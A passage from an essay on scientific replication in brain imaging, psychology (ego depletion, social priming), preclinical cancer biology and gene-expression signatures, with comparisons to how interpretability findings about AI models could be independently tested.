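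The same scanner produced both the surgical maps and the failed biomarkers because they depend on different parts of the signal. Suppose tapping a finger raises the signal in the brain's hand area by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5% between people. The average response is two standard deviations above zero, so about five volunteers are enough to detect it. A researcher who asks whether anxious people respond more strongly is studying only the variation between people, part of which is noise. If the correlation with anxiety is 0.06, the study needs 2,200 people, even though it uses the same task and brain region.

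Interpretability has a similar divide. Some researchers change one word in a prompt, or switch off one component, and see how the same network responds. This is the equivalent of a within-person design, and they can easily repeat it thousands of times. Researchers who ask what distinguishes honest networks from deceptive ones have to compare separate networks. If they have trained only 20, running another million prompts will make the measurement of each network more precise but won't increase the sample size.

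## Many laboratories repeating one experiment: ego depletion and social priming

Psychologists have tested their published findings more directly than brain imaging researchers have, by having new teams repeat the experiments on new people. In the two broadest projects, between a third and a half of the results replicated. For two famous effects, ego depletion and social priming, dozens of laboratories ran the same experiment, and their pooled data showed little or no sign of either effect.

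### One hundred studies, repeated once

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. Its 270 researchers used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review each plan, and registered the plan publicly before repeating the study. They usually repeated the last experiment in a paper, and they tested one result from each study.

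Ninety-seven of the original results were positive. The share that replicated depends on the criterion for replication. The table also shows results separately for a social psychology journal and a cognitive psychology journal.

| Criterion for success | All studies | Social journal | Cognitive journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant again, in the same direction | 36% | 23% | 48% |
| Original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 34% | 62% |
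| The replication team judged that it had replicated | 39% | 25% | 54% |
| Significant when old and new data are pooled | 68% | 43% | 86% |

The last row makes the original results look better than they should, because it counts the original data as evidence for those results. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

The 36% does not mean that the other 64% were false. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 of the 97 positive results should have come out significant again if all the effects were real and as large as reported. But a study with a 92% chance of detecting an effect has only about a 39% chance of detecting one half that size. If every effect had been real but half as large as reported, about 38 would have replicated, close to the actual 35. However, the p-values of the failed replications are evidence against this explanation.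 They were spread almost evenly, as they are when there is no effect, whereas real but smaller effects would have produced more low p-values.

Across the journals, 25% of social psychology results replicated, compared with 50% of cognitive ones. Effects shrank by a similar amount in both fields, but the social ones were smaller to begin with. Cognitive psychologists also use within-person designs more often, which need fewer participants. Results with stronger original evidence replicated more often, with 63% of those with p-values below 0.001 replicating, against 18% of those above 0.04. The experience of the original and replication teams made little difference.

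### Were the replications faithful?

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, replied that the data were consistent with a very high rate of replication. They complained that some replications had changed the experiment. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon.

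To estimate how many failures such changes could cause, they turned to Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories had each repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and checked how often the others fell within its confidence interval. Only 65.5% did, so they expected about 34 of the 100 replications to fail even if every original finding was true. Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the collaboration, in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, that the "replication" had the larger effect in about half of the mismatches between Many Labs sites. In the collaboration's data, 83% of replications had the smaller effect, and random differences between laboratories can't explain that imbalance. Lakens (2016), in *The statistical conclusions in Gilbert*, thought that the confidence-interval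 measure was close to uninterpretable and that the collaboration should not have used it.

Gilbert's group also pointed out that Many Labs had replicated 85% of its studies when it pooled data from all the sites. But the project's organisers had hand-picked those studies, and many were classics. Anderson and colleagues noted that Many Labs 3, which had a similar design, replicated only 30%.

The critics' best argument was that 59.7% of studies replicated when the original researchers had endorsed the replication plan, compared with 15.4% when they had not. This correlation could mean that unfaithful replications fail, but it could also mean that researchers who doubted their own finding were slower to endorse a test of it. Most of the researchers counted as not endorsing the plan had never answered.

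*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, 2020) ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. The organisers took ten replications whose designs the original authors had criticised, had experts review and revise the plans, and then ran both the old and the revised versions. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies are a small sample, but the complaint about fidelity should have been strongest for these ten.

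### SCORE

The largest project since then is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 articles from across the social sciences, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Most of those articles went through checks other than replication. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes parallel work on whether reanalysing the same data gives the same answer and whether anyone can predict which findings will replicate.

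*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counted by paper, 49.3% replicated with a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, or from about 6% of the variation explained to about 1%. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures of replication.

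Psychology's replication rate was 49.0%, compared with 36% in the 2015 project. The two projects sampled different journals and years, so the difference isn't evidence of improvement, and within SCORE the rate did not change significantly with the year of publication. Psychology's rate was within the range for business, economics, education, political science and sociology, which ran from 42.5% to 63.1%. Differences of that size could easily be chance in samples as small as 13 papers.

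Both projects mostly tried to replicate each finding once, so we can learn a good deal from them about a literature as a whole but little about any single effect. To settle whether one effect exists, many laboratories have to run the same experiment.

### From radishes to a limited resource

In 1998 Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others were allowed only radishes. All of them then worked on puzzles that they didn't know were unsolvable. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the biscuit group after about 19, and a group that had skipped the food after about 21. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, which resisting the biscuits had used up. He called this ego depletion.

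In hundreds of experiments, participants did one task that demands self-control and then a second, unrelated one. In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined 198 of these experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations. A study needs about 41 people in each group to have 80% power to detect an effect that large.

If journals prefer significant results, small published studies will report larger effects than big ones, because small samples exaggerate the effects that reach significance. One correction fits a line through the published results:

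d = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error of the study)

A study's standard error measures its imprecision and shrinks as the sample grows, so b₀ estimates what an infinitely large study would find. In 2014, Carter and McCullough applied this method to Hagger's 198 experiments and could not distinguish the estimate from zero. A new meta-analysis by Carter and colleagues in 2015, which included unpublished experiments, gave a similar result. Defenders objected to the method with some reason, since it can give badly wrong estimates when the true effect varies from study to study, for instance if researchers use small samples because they expect a strong manipulation to work. *Is Ego Depletion Real*, a 2018 review of the arguments, found the existing evidence inconclusive.

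### Twenty-three laboratories, then thirty-six

*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports an experiment run by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People first did a computer task in which they pressed a key for words containing the letter "e". In the demanding version, they had to hold back when another vowel was nearby. They then did a test of attention. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The upper limit was less than a quarter of the 0.62 that Hagger's earlier meta-analysis had found.

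Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, answered that the replication had used the wrong task. They argued that purely cognitive exercises at a keyboard might be a poor way to study self-control, and recommended studying impulsive and emotional behaviour instead. They had approved the task beforehand, but according to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they said they had felt pressed for time and had meant only "Sure, go ahead". *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defender's first-person essay, adds that the task mostly failed to deplete anybody. In a book chapter, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) also conceded that the theory needed updating. In the newer version, people hold back to conserve their willpower rather than running out of it.

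Baumeister and Vohs also promised a test of their own, which Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Experts in depletion research proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. The two chosen procedures were both common in the literature. In one, people crossed out every "e" on a printed page, then either continued or switched to a more complicated rule, and afterwards tried to trace geometric figures, most of which were impossible. In the other, they wrote a story with or without a ban on the letters "a" and "n", then answered questions that required careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon has. Independent analysts ran the main tests before the two lead authors saw the data.

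| Procedure | Laboratories | People analysed | Extra effort people reported (d) | Loss of self-control afterwards (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing out letters | 20 | 1,216 | 0.46 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Writing a story | 16 | 1,245 | 3.09 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Both | 36 | 2,461 | 1.64 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The data were about four times as likely if the effect was zero as if it was around 0.30, the compromise figure the team had chosen beforehand. One of the 36 laboratories found a significant effect, at d = 0.54, and chance alone would produce about one such result in the predicted direction. If that laboratory had worked alone, it could have published a successful replication with an effect close to the 2010 average, while the other 35 might have published nothing.

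The design thoroughly addressed the complaint about the wrong task. Vohs was a leading defender of ego depletion, the tasks were ones the field already used, and only one of the four involved anything like the keyboard exercises she had criticised.

The complaint about weak manipulation is harder to dismiss. People found the demanding tasks much more effortful, but their tiredness rose by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Those who reported more fatigue also showed a larger effect. However, fatigue wasn't randomly assigned, the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their fatigue only after the second task, so a bad experience with that task could have affected their ratings. Contrary to the theory, the story task was by far the more effortful of the two procedures but had no effect, although the second tasks differed too, so the comparison isn't clean. A more basic problem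 with the complaint is that earlier researchers reported sizeable effects using these same short tasks. If five minutes of awkward writing is too little to deplete anyone, their positive results need some other explanation.

A small effect remains possible. The team excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, far more than it had expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Another multi-laboratory test, by Dang and colleagues, found an effect of 0.10. Schmeichel, the project's other leader, had also published two large preregistered experiments in 2019 in which the story task reduced control of attention. But to detect an effect of 0.08 with 80% power, a researcher needs about 2,450 people in each group, 60 times the number that the 2010 figure implied, so almost none of the original experiments could have detected it.

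The 2021 test did not address the revised theory's call for longer and more tiring tasks. *Self-control and limited willpower*, a 2024 review by proponents, emphasises such tasks and describes replicability as "now well established". That claim is hard to reconcile with three multi-laboratory estimates of 0.10 or less, unless it refers to a different and stronger procedure, which would need its own multi-laboratory test. Lakatos's test, discussed later, addresses whether such revisions rescue a theory or only protect it. Ego depletion research has not ended by the definition used here, because some specialists still pursue it, but its usual short experiments have failed.

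### Old age in a corridor

Social priming is the claim that a passing reminder of an idea changes how people behave without their noticing. In the best-known study, published in 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows asked students to make sentences out of scrambled words. Half the students got some words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". The researchers then secretly timed the students walking about ten metres down a corridor. Those who had seen the old-age words took roughly 8.3 seconds, and the others took 7.3. The study had 30 students, and a repeat with 30 more gave almost the same result.

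Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the study with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found that the words made no difference. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Primed people walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. Bargh disputed the procedure, but the result suggested that the original experimenters could have influenced the students without meaning to.

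In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman wrote of social priming findings that "disbelief is not an option". In September 2012 he sent priming researchers an open letter saying that he still believed in the effects but saw "a train wreck looming". He urged a group of laboratories to replicate one another's work in a chain, but the researchers did not take up the plan. In 2017 he wrote that he had put too much faith in underpowered studies.

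A 1998 paper reported that people who spent a few minutes thinking about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than people who thought about football hooligans. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) coordinated 40 laboratories to repeat the experiment, and in the 23 that met all the criteria for the main analysis, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) then collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. Only 17% were significant in the original direction. The strongest predictor of success was whether the team included an original author. Of the 18 replications that did, 12 succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the 52 independent replications succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002. Doyen's experiment offers a simpler explanation for this difference than a skill that only the original authors have.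 Even if they do have such a skill, an effect that only its discoverers can produce is of little use to anybody else. Original authors may also be more willing to publish the replications that worked.

### Why "doctor" still primes "nurse"

Another kind of priming, called semantic priming, has held up. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster if they have just read "doctor" than if they have just read "bread". Meyer and Schvaneveldt reported this in 1971, and in 2025 Buchanan and colleagues confirmed it with about 25,000 people in 19 languages.

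The designs are very different. A semantic priming experiment measures each person hundreds of times under both conditions, whereas Bargh's students each walked down the corridor once, under one condition. Suppose that a prime really speeds people up by 30 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20 between people. Suppose also that a person's response times vary by 150 milliseconds from trial to trial, and that people's average speeds differ by 100. With 100 trials per condition, the error in one person's measured effect is

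150 × √(2/100) ≈ 21 milliseconds

When the real differences between people are included, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(20² + 21²), or about 29. The average effect is about one standard deviation, so ten people are enough for 80% power. If instead each person does a single trial in one condition, the standard deviation is √(100² + 150²), or about 180, and the same power requires about 570 people in each group.

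A laboratory with 30 students could reliably detect semantic priming but could not have detected a social effect of similar size. That explains why the early evidence for social priming was so poor, but not why the effects disappeared in studies with thousands of people, which had enough statistical power. They more likely disappeared because the claims for social priming were more ambitious. Semantic priming affects an immediate response to a related word and usually fades within seconds, whereas social priming was supposed to alter complex behaviour minutes later. Some effects fall between the two, though. Payne and colleagues (2016) flashed words about betting or passing just before each decision in a gambling game, and in six experiments with 988 people the words consistently swayed uncertain decisions.

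### Deciding the analysis before seeing the data

Finding errors by repeating experiments is expensive, so psychologists also tried to prevent errors. In preregistration, researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, so that readers can tell predictions from explanations added later. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the result, which removes most of the reward for a positive one.

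Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which often test doubtful claims, but among those with original hypotheses the figure was still only 50%. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, few researchers can be right 96% of the time, particularly with the low statistical power typical of psychology studies.

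Preregistration alone seems to do less. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared preregistered psychology studies with similar ones that had no registered plan. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, although they more often had larger samples. A plan does little to constrain researchers if nobody checks the paper against it. Vallesi (2025), in *Credibility revolution*, points out that preregistration is still voluntary and that a registered hypothesis can be as badly thought out as any other.

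Preregistration can fail even among its advocates. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues, including leaders of the reform movement, reported that four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods had replicated 86% of their new discoveries. They stated that they had preregistered all their analyses, but they had not preregistered the one behind the main result, and the project had begun as a study of why effects shrink when people repeat experiments. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The individual experiments may well be sound, but the paper is no longer evidence that these practices produce a high replication rate.

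### Many laboratories and many networks

When dozens of laboratories follow one plan and publish every result, they can estimate an effect precisely, with little room to select favorable results. They can also check whether the effect depends on who runs the experiment. In the 2021 depletion test, only about 3% of the variation between laboratories went beyond what chance would produce, which makes it unlikely that some experimenters are especially skilled at producing the effect.

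But repetition cannot correct a mistake that every laboratory shares. Both the Open Science Collaboration and Tyner and colleagues stress that a finding can replicate and still have the wrong explanation. A failed replication counts against the procedure tested and only indirectly against the theory, since another procedure might produce the effect.

Anyone who reruns an interpretability experiment with the same code on the same published model should get the same numbers. Like recalculating the averages from the corridor study, this only checks for errors in the code and the reporting. The equivalent of repeating that study with new students is testing new networks, with new prompts where the claim is meant to be general. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1% to 5% of neurons behaved consistently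 across them. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of models of several sizes, and found that the algorithm often stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. Researchers should therefore not expect a claim about "neuron 221" to replicate in another network, though a claim about an algorithm might.

Each of these was one team's project, and interpretability does not seem to have had a coordinated test on the scale of those in psychology. The depletion test would be a good template. The inventors of a method would choose the tasks and state in advance what result would count against it, and independent teams would then apply it to networks that nobody had examined. This would cost far less with small models than recruiting 3,500 students did. It may be impossible with the largest models, because a company trains only a few of them and often keeps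 the weights private.

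## Repeating laboratory biology: drug companies and public replication projects

Drug companies ran some of the first large batches of replications in laboratory biology. They wanted to know whether a published discovery was worth investing in, whereas psychologists repeated one another's experiments mainly to find out how reliable their field was. The companies reported dismal results but kept the details secret. Public projects have since tried to do the same work in the open.

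### Why a drug company checks

Preclinical research is the work on cells and animals that comes before trials in people. A typical paper might report that blocking a certain protein slows tumour growth in mice, which makes the protein a possible drug target. Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah (2011), who worked at Bayer, wrote in *Believe it or not* that a company may end up spending hundreds of millions of euros pursuing such a target. Checking the published result first sometimes took Bayer the equivalent of three or four full-time staff for six to twelve months.

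Checking a published drug target can be worth the money even if most papers are right. Suppose a check costs €1 million, and a company spends €50 million on a false target before giving up. If only one published target in ten is false, a reliable check avoids an average of €5 million in wasted spending per target.

Academic researchers, by contrast, can often build on a false result and still publish. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes papers that Amgen, an American biotechnology company, could not confirm but that had each led to hundreds of further publications. The later researchers had extended the original finding without testing whether it was true.

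### Bayer and Amgen

At Bayer, Prinz and colleagues surveyed the scientists who had worked on early-stage projects over the previous four years. The 23 laboratory heads who replied described 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer. The published data agreed completely with Bayer's own in 20% to 25% of projects. In almost two thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project or, more often, ended it.

Bayer therefore counted a replication as successful when the people running the project judged that their data agreed with the published data. The letter gives no statistical test common to all the projects. It reports that Bayer found inconsistencies even when it copied the published procedure exactly, and that results from several independent groups were no more reproducible than results from one. Candidate-gene researchers likewise had dozens of papers supporting an effect that did not exist.

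Amgen's scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" cancer papers over about ten years and succeeded with six, or 11%. They had deliberately picked papers that reported something completely new, so the figure probably understates the reliability of ordinary papers. Their standard was also demanding. They counted a finding as "non-reproduced" if it was not robust enough to drive a drug programme, and they tested findings in additional cell or animal models as well as the original one, so a result that held up in only one strain of mouse could have counted as a failure.

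Neither company named the papers or released its data, so outsiders can't check whether the experiments were competent or the standards reasonable. The two reports also may not be independent, since Begley and Ellis thought some papers could be in both.

### Fifty experiments out of 193

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, published its plans, data and results. Its organisers selected 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012 (the match with Amgen's 53 is a coincidence). They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

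*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest. No paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking questions. Many left out basic details such as how many cells to inject into a mouse. The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never answered. For 68%, the team could not get the data behind the published result.

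Getting materials caused further delays. One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA used to put a gene into cells, but after more than a year the two institutions still had not finalised the legal agreement, so the team had to make the plasmid itself. Two thirds of the experiments that began needed changes, even though experts had reviewed the plans. In one, the cells that were supposed to form tumours in mice did not. The team also dropped some workable experiments to afford finishing others. The process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, nearly four years.

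*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compares the 158 results of the 50 completed experiments with the originals. The table covers the roughly 100 positive results for which the original papers gave numbers.

| Criterion | All | Animal experiments | Other experiments, mostly on cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% | 63% | 85% |
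| Significant again, in the same direction | 43% | 12% | 54% |
| Original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Significant when old and new data are pooled | 62% | 52% | 65% |
| Effect at least as large as the original | 3% | 0% | 4% |

If the original effects had been accurate, about 87% should have been significant again. Effects shrank by a similar proportion in both kinds of experiment, so the figure for animal experiments is probably low because their original effects were smaller. However, none of the original animal experiments reported blinding (keeping experimenters unaware of which animals had received the treatment).

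The median effect fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43. The team had planned its sample sizes to detect effects as large as the original ones. Four animals per group are enough to detect an effect of 2.96, but detecting one of 0.43 takes about 85 per group. The median replication had a sample of 12, and two groups of six have only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. Many of the failed replications therefore cannot distinguish a small effect from none, but they are much better evidence that the original papers exaggerated the size of their effects.

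The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported its results in 2025, drew experiments at random from two decades of Brazilian biomedical research instead of choosing famous papers. All the experiments used one of three routine methods: a test of cell metabolism, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories took part, and the project planned for three of them to repeat each experiment. Of the 47 experiments with valid replications, between 15% and 45% were replicated successfully, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than the new ones. The two projects measured effects in different ways, so the drops in effect size aren't directly comparable. But the Brazilian results make it unlikely that replication failures are confined to surprising claims in leading journals.

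Smaller efforts elsewhere have gone no better. Errington, Mathur and colleagues cite a programme that repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury and clearly replicated two, one of them much more weakly than the original.

### Missing skill or missing effect

In *The risks of the replication drive* (2013), published before most of the results existed, the cancer biologist Mina Bissell warned that this kind of project could cause promising research to be shelved and damage the reputations of careful scientists. She argued that the experiments are difficult and that an outsider who fails to replicate one may lack the skill.

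In a later example from Bissell's own laboratory, two expert groups, one in Berkeley and one in Boston, kept getting different results when they sorted cells from human breast tissue, although they used the same protocol and equipment (Hines et al., 2014). They took about a year to find the cause. One group had been stirring the tissue vigorously for several hours, and the other had been rocking it gently for about a day. A replication team that made only one attempt would have reported a failure.

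The Brazilian project also gives this objection some support. An independent committee rejected about a third of its 143 replications as invalid, so even routine experiments often did not go to plan.

But when a result failed to replicate, Amgen's scientists had gone back to the original researchers. They exchanged materials and repeated the experiments under those researchers' direction, sometimes in the original laboratory, and still confirmed only six papers. They also learned that some of the researchers had left out experiments that did not support their hypothesis. The cancer biology project tested the objection by checking whether replications did better when the original researchers had shared materials or given good advice. Neither made a consistent difference, but with so few experiments, the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit.

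Some technical objections also appeared only after a replication failed. Before one experiment, expert reviewers accepted a plan to use different cell lines from the original study because both sets came from the same type of cancer. When the result was negative, reviewers blamed the cell lines and wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive". They might have been right about the cells, but finding out would have taken another experiment.

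The objection is weakest when someone wants to use the finding. An effect that disappears when a competent laboratory stirs its samples differently may be real, but a company can hardly expect it to carry over from mice to thousands of patients.

### Who benefited from the companies' checks

The checks probably saved the companies money, although nobody outside can say how much. A check can also reject a good target, and a company that drops one may never discover its mistake. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine used to choose which treatments to test on people. They point out that the replication projects show how often it lets false findings through, but that nobody yet knows how often it rejects real ones.

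The checks did much less to correct the literature. Begley and Ellis counted citations of the 53 papers. In the most prestigious journals, papers that Amgen could not confirm had an average of 248 citations, compared with 231 for those it could. In other journals the averages were 169 and 13. A few heavily cited papers pull these averages up, but a reader could not have used citations to tell which papers would fail. Some of the unconfirmed work had led to clinical trials, in which patients took treatments that probably would not help them.

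Amgen had little reason to prevent this. Publishing a failed replication takes staff time, annoys academic collaborators, and saves rival companies the cost of repeating the experiment themselves. In 2016 Amgen published details of only three failures, though it had been checking papers for over a decade.

An organisation that works for patients has better incentives. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory, used mice to retest more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS, and none worked. Eight of the drugs had already failed in trials involving thousands of people. The institute published its results, so other laboratories could learn from them.

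The companies' two short reports did help to motivate the public projects. Nobody has repeated these projects on recent papers, so it is hard to tell whether preclinical papers have become more reliable since then. The incentives have not changed much. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Moher, 2024) surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers, of whom 67% said that their institution valued new research over replication and 83% thought that replications were harder to fund. Only 7% of those invited gave usable answers, and people worried about reproducibility may have been keener to respond.

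The drug companies privately ran independent repeats of the most important experiments in published papers. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, is still arguing for such repeats, but before publication, and suggests that funders could set aside part of each grant to pay for them. The US National Institutes of Health has its own replication plan, but Reason (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything*, that the agency asked the researchers it funds whether it should audit them.

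Stroke research has gone further. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* describes how six laboratories together tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents, with random assignment and blinded scoring, and dropped weak candidates along the way. Only uric acid passed. This is close to what Amgen did, except that the results are public.

### When the user is also the producer

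In these cases the people who checked were mostly those who stood to lose from a false finding. AI companies are in a similar position when they use interpretability tools, for example to investigate why a model misbehaved. A misleading tool wastes their engineers' time, so they have reason to test it first. Google DeepMind ran such a test when it compared SAEs with a simple baseline. Unlike Bayer and Amgen, it published the result and named the method.

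But Bayer had no stake in the papers it checked, whereas AI companies invented many of the methods they use. A company benefits when its own method looks good, and it may want to tell the public that it can see what its models are thinking. Several teams have nevertheless published damaging tests of their own methods, so this conflict of interest doesn't always suppress bad results, but it is a good reason to want tests by outsiders too.

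Outsiders could run those tests far more easily than the cancer biologists could. Cells change as they grow, and no two mice are the same, but a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. A researcher can download Gemma-2-2B in minutes instead of negotiating for a year over a plasmid. If the code is also public, it records procedural details comparable to the stirring speed, so a failed replication is much harder to blame on missing skill. These advantages disappear when the weights are private, and outsiders can then check a claim about the model little better than readers could check the Amgen report.

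The comparison also fails when nobody catches a false finding. In medicine, regulators require trials in people, and most candidates fail before approval. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Macleod, 2024) reviewed 367 treatments that had been tested in animals. Half of them reached a study in humans, but only 5% won approval. Positive results in animals and in people agreed 86% of the time, and drugs fail for other reasons too, so the approval rate doesn't mean that 95% of the animal results were false. But it does mean that a company with a bad target will usually find out, at great expense.

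Interpretability findings face no comparable trial. Users of a tool that is supposed to detect harmful requests can count its mistakes within days, but when a tool is supposed to show that a model has no hidden aims, a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years, and the AI company may not be the one that suffers for it. Researchers can partly make up for this by training a model to have a known hidden aim and checking whether the tool finds it, as in the auditing benchmark on which natural-language autoencoders did well. However, a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

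## Reconstructing an analysis and testing it on new patients: gene-expression signatures

In the 2000s, cancer researchers began using the activity of many genes at once to predict how patients would fare or which drug would help them. Doctors still use some of these tests to decide who needs chemotherapy. Others reached clinical trials at Duke University in North Carolina but were later discredited. Impressive papers supported both groups of tests, and outside statisticians and large trials in new patients were needed to identify the reliable ones.

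### A near-perfect test made of noise

A gene is active when a cell is copying it into RNA, the first step in making a protein. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour sample. A gene-expression signature is a list of genes plus a formula that turns their activity into a prediction, such as a high or low risk that the cancer will spread.

The main danger is overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in the patients used to build it. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients, half of whom relapsed, and none of the genes has anything to do with relapse. The researcher picks the 70 genes that differ most between the two groups. By luck alone, these differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. The researcher then gives each patient a score by adding up the 70 genes, with a minus sign for those that were less active in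 patients who relapsed. The lucky differences now all point the same way, while the rest of the noise partly cancels out, so the average scores of the two groups differ by about

0.6 × √70 ≈ 5 standard deviations

A cut-off halfway between the groups classifies about 99 of the 100 patients correctly, but it does no better than chance in new patients. This is circular analysis again, and combining many genes makes the exaggeration far larger than it was for a single voxel.

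It happens with real data too. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* describes signatures that a computer optimised on one group of patients. In that group, their hazard ratio was over 20, meaning that high-risk patients had bad outcomes at more than 20 times the rate of the others. The signatures were useless in other groups of patients.

### Random genes that predict survival

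A signature can also work in new patients without meaning what its discoverers think. Many cancer researchers study a mechanism in mice or cells, derive a signature of it, show that the signature predicts patients' survival, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning with three signatures that had nothing to do with cancer, and all three predicted survival in 295 Dutch patients. One signature reflected the effect of laughing after a meal, another reflected gene expression in the brains of mice that had lost fights, and the third reflected which part of the body a skin cell came from.

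The team then compared 47 published breast-cancer signatures with random gene sets, drawing 1,000 sets of the same size for each signature. About 60% of the published signatures were not significantly better than random sets, and 11 of the 47 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly linked to survival.

The explanation is cell growth. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and growth affects the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of growth from 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue rises and falls with that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of measured genes were correlated with this index. After the team adjusted for it, most signatures lost nearly all their predictive power, although a few kept a strong link to survival. Removing the known cell-division genes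 from a signature did not remove the influence of growth, because the remaining genes still tracked it. The team compares the usual reasoning to concluding that televisions lengthen lives because countries with more of them have higher life expectancy.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three odd signatures had fairly weak effects, and that a random signature that works in one group of patients will fail in others. The second point does not hold for breast cancer, where Venet's team repeated its analysis on a second group and got similar results. It may hold for pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than five million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in three groups of patients and none did in a fourth.

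The result undermines claims about mechanisms, but Venet's team stresses that it does not affect clinical usefulness. A doctor can use an accurate measure of growth to predict whether a cancer will return, even if researchers learn nothing new from it about why tumours spread.

### Working backwards from the published figures

In October 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported that signatures could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They used a public panel of 60 cancer cell lines, which are cancer cells grown continuously in laboratories. For each drug, they found the genes whose activity differed most between the most and least sensitive lines, then applied a formula based on those genes to patients' tumours. *Discover* magazine named the work one of the year's top six genetics stories. A follow-up study suggested that choosing drugs this way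 could raise the share of breast-cancer patients who respond from 44% to 70%.

Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there to look into it. The papers did not describe the analysis fully, so the statisticians used the raw data and published figures to infer what the Duke team must have done. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reported a series of errors:

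- For doxorubicin, the test data came from a study with 94 sensitive samples and 28 resistant ones. Duke had reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant. Only 84 of its 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.
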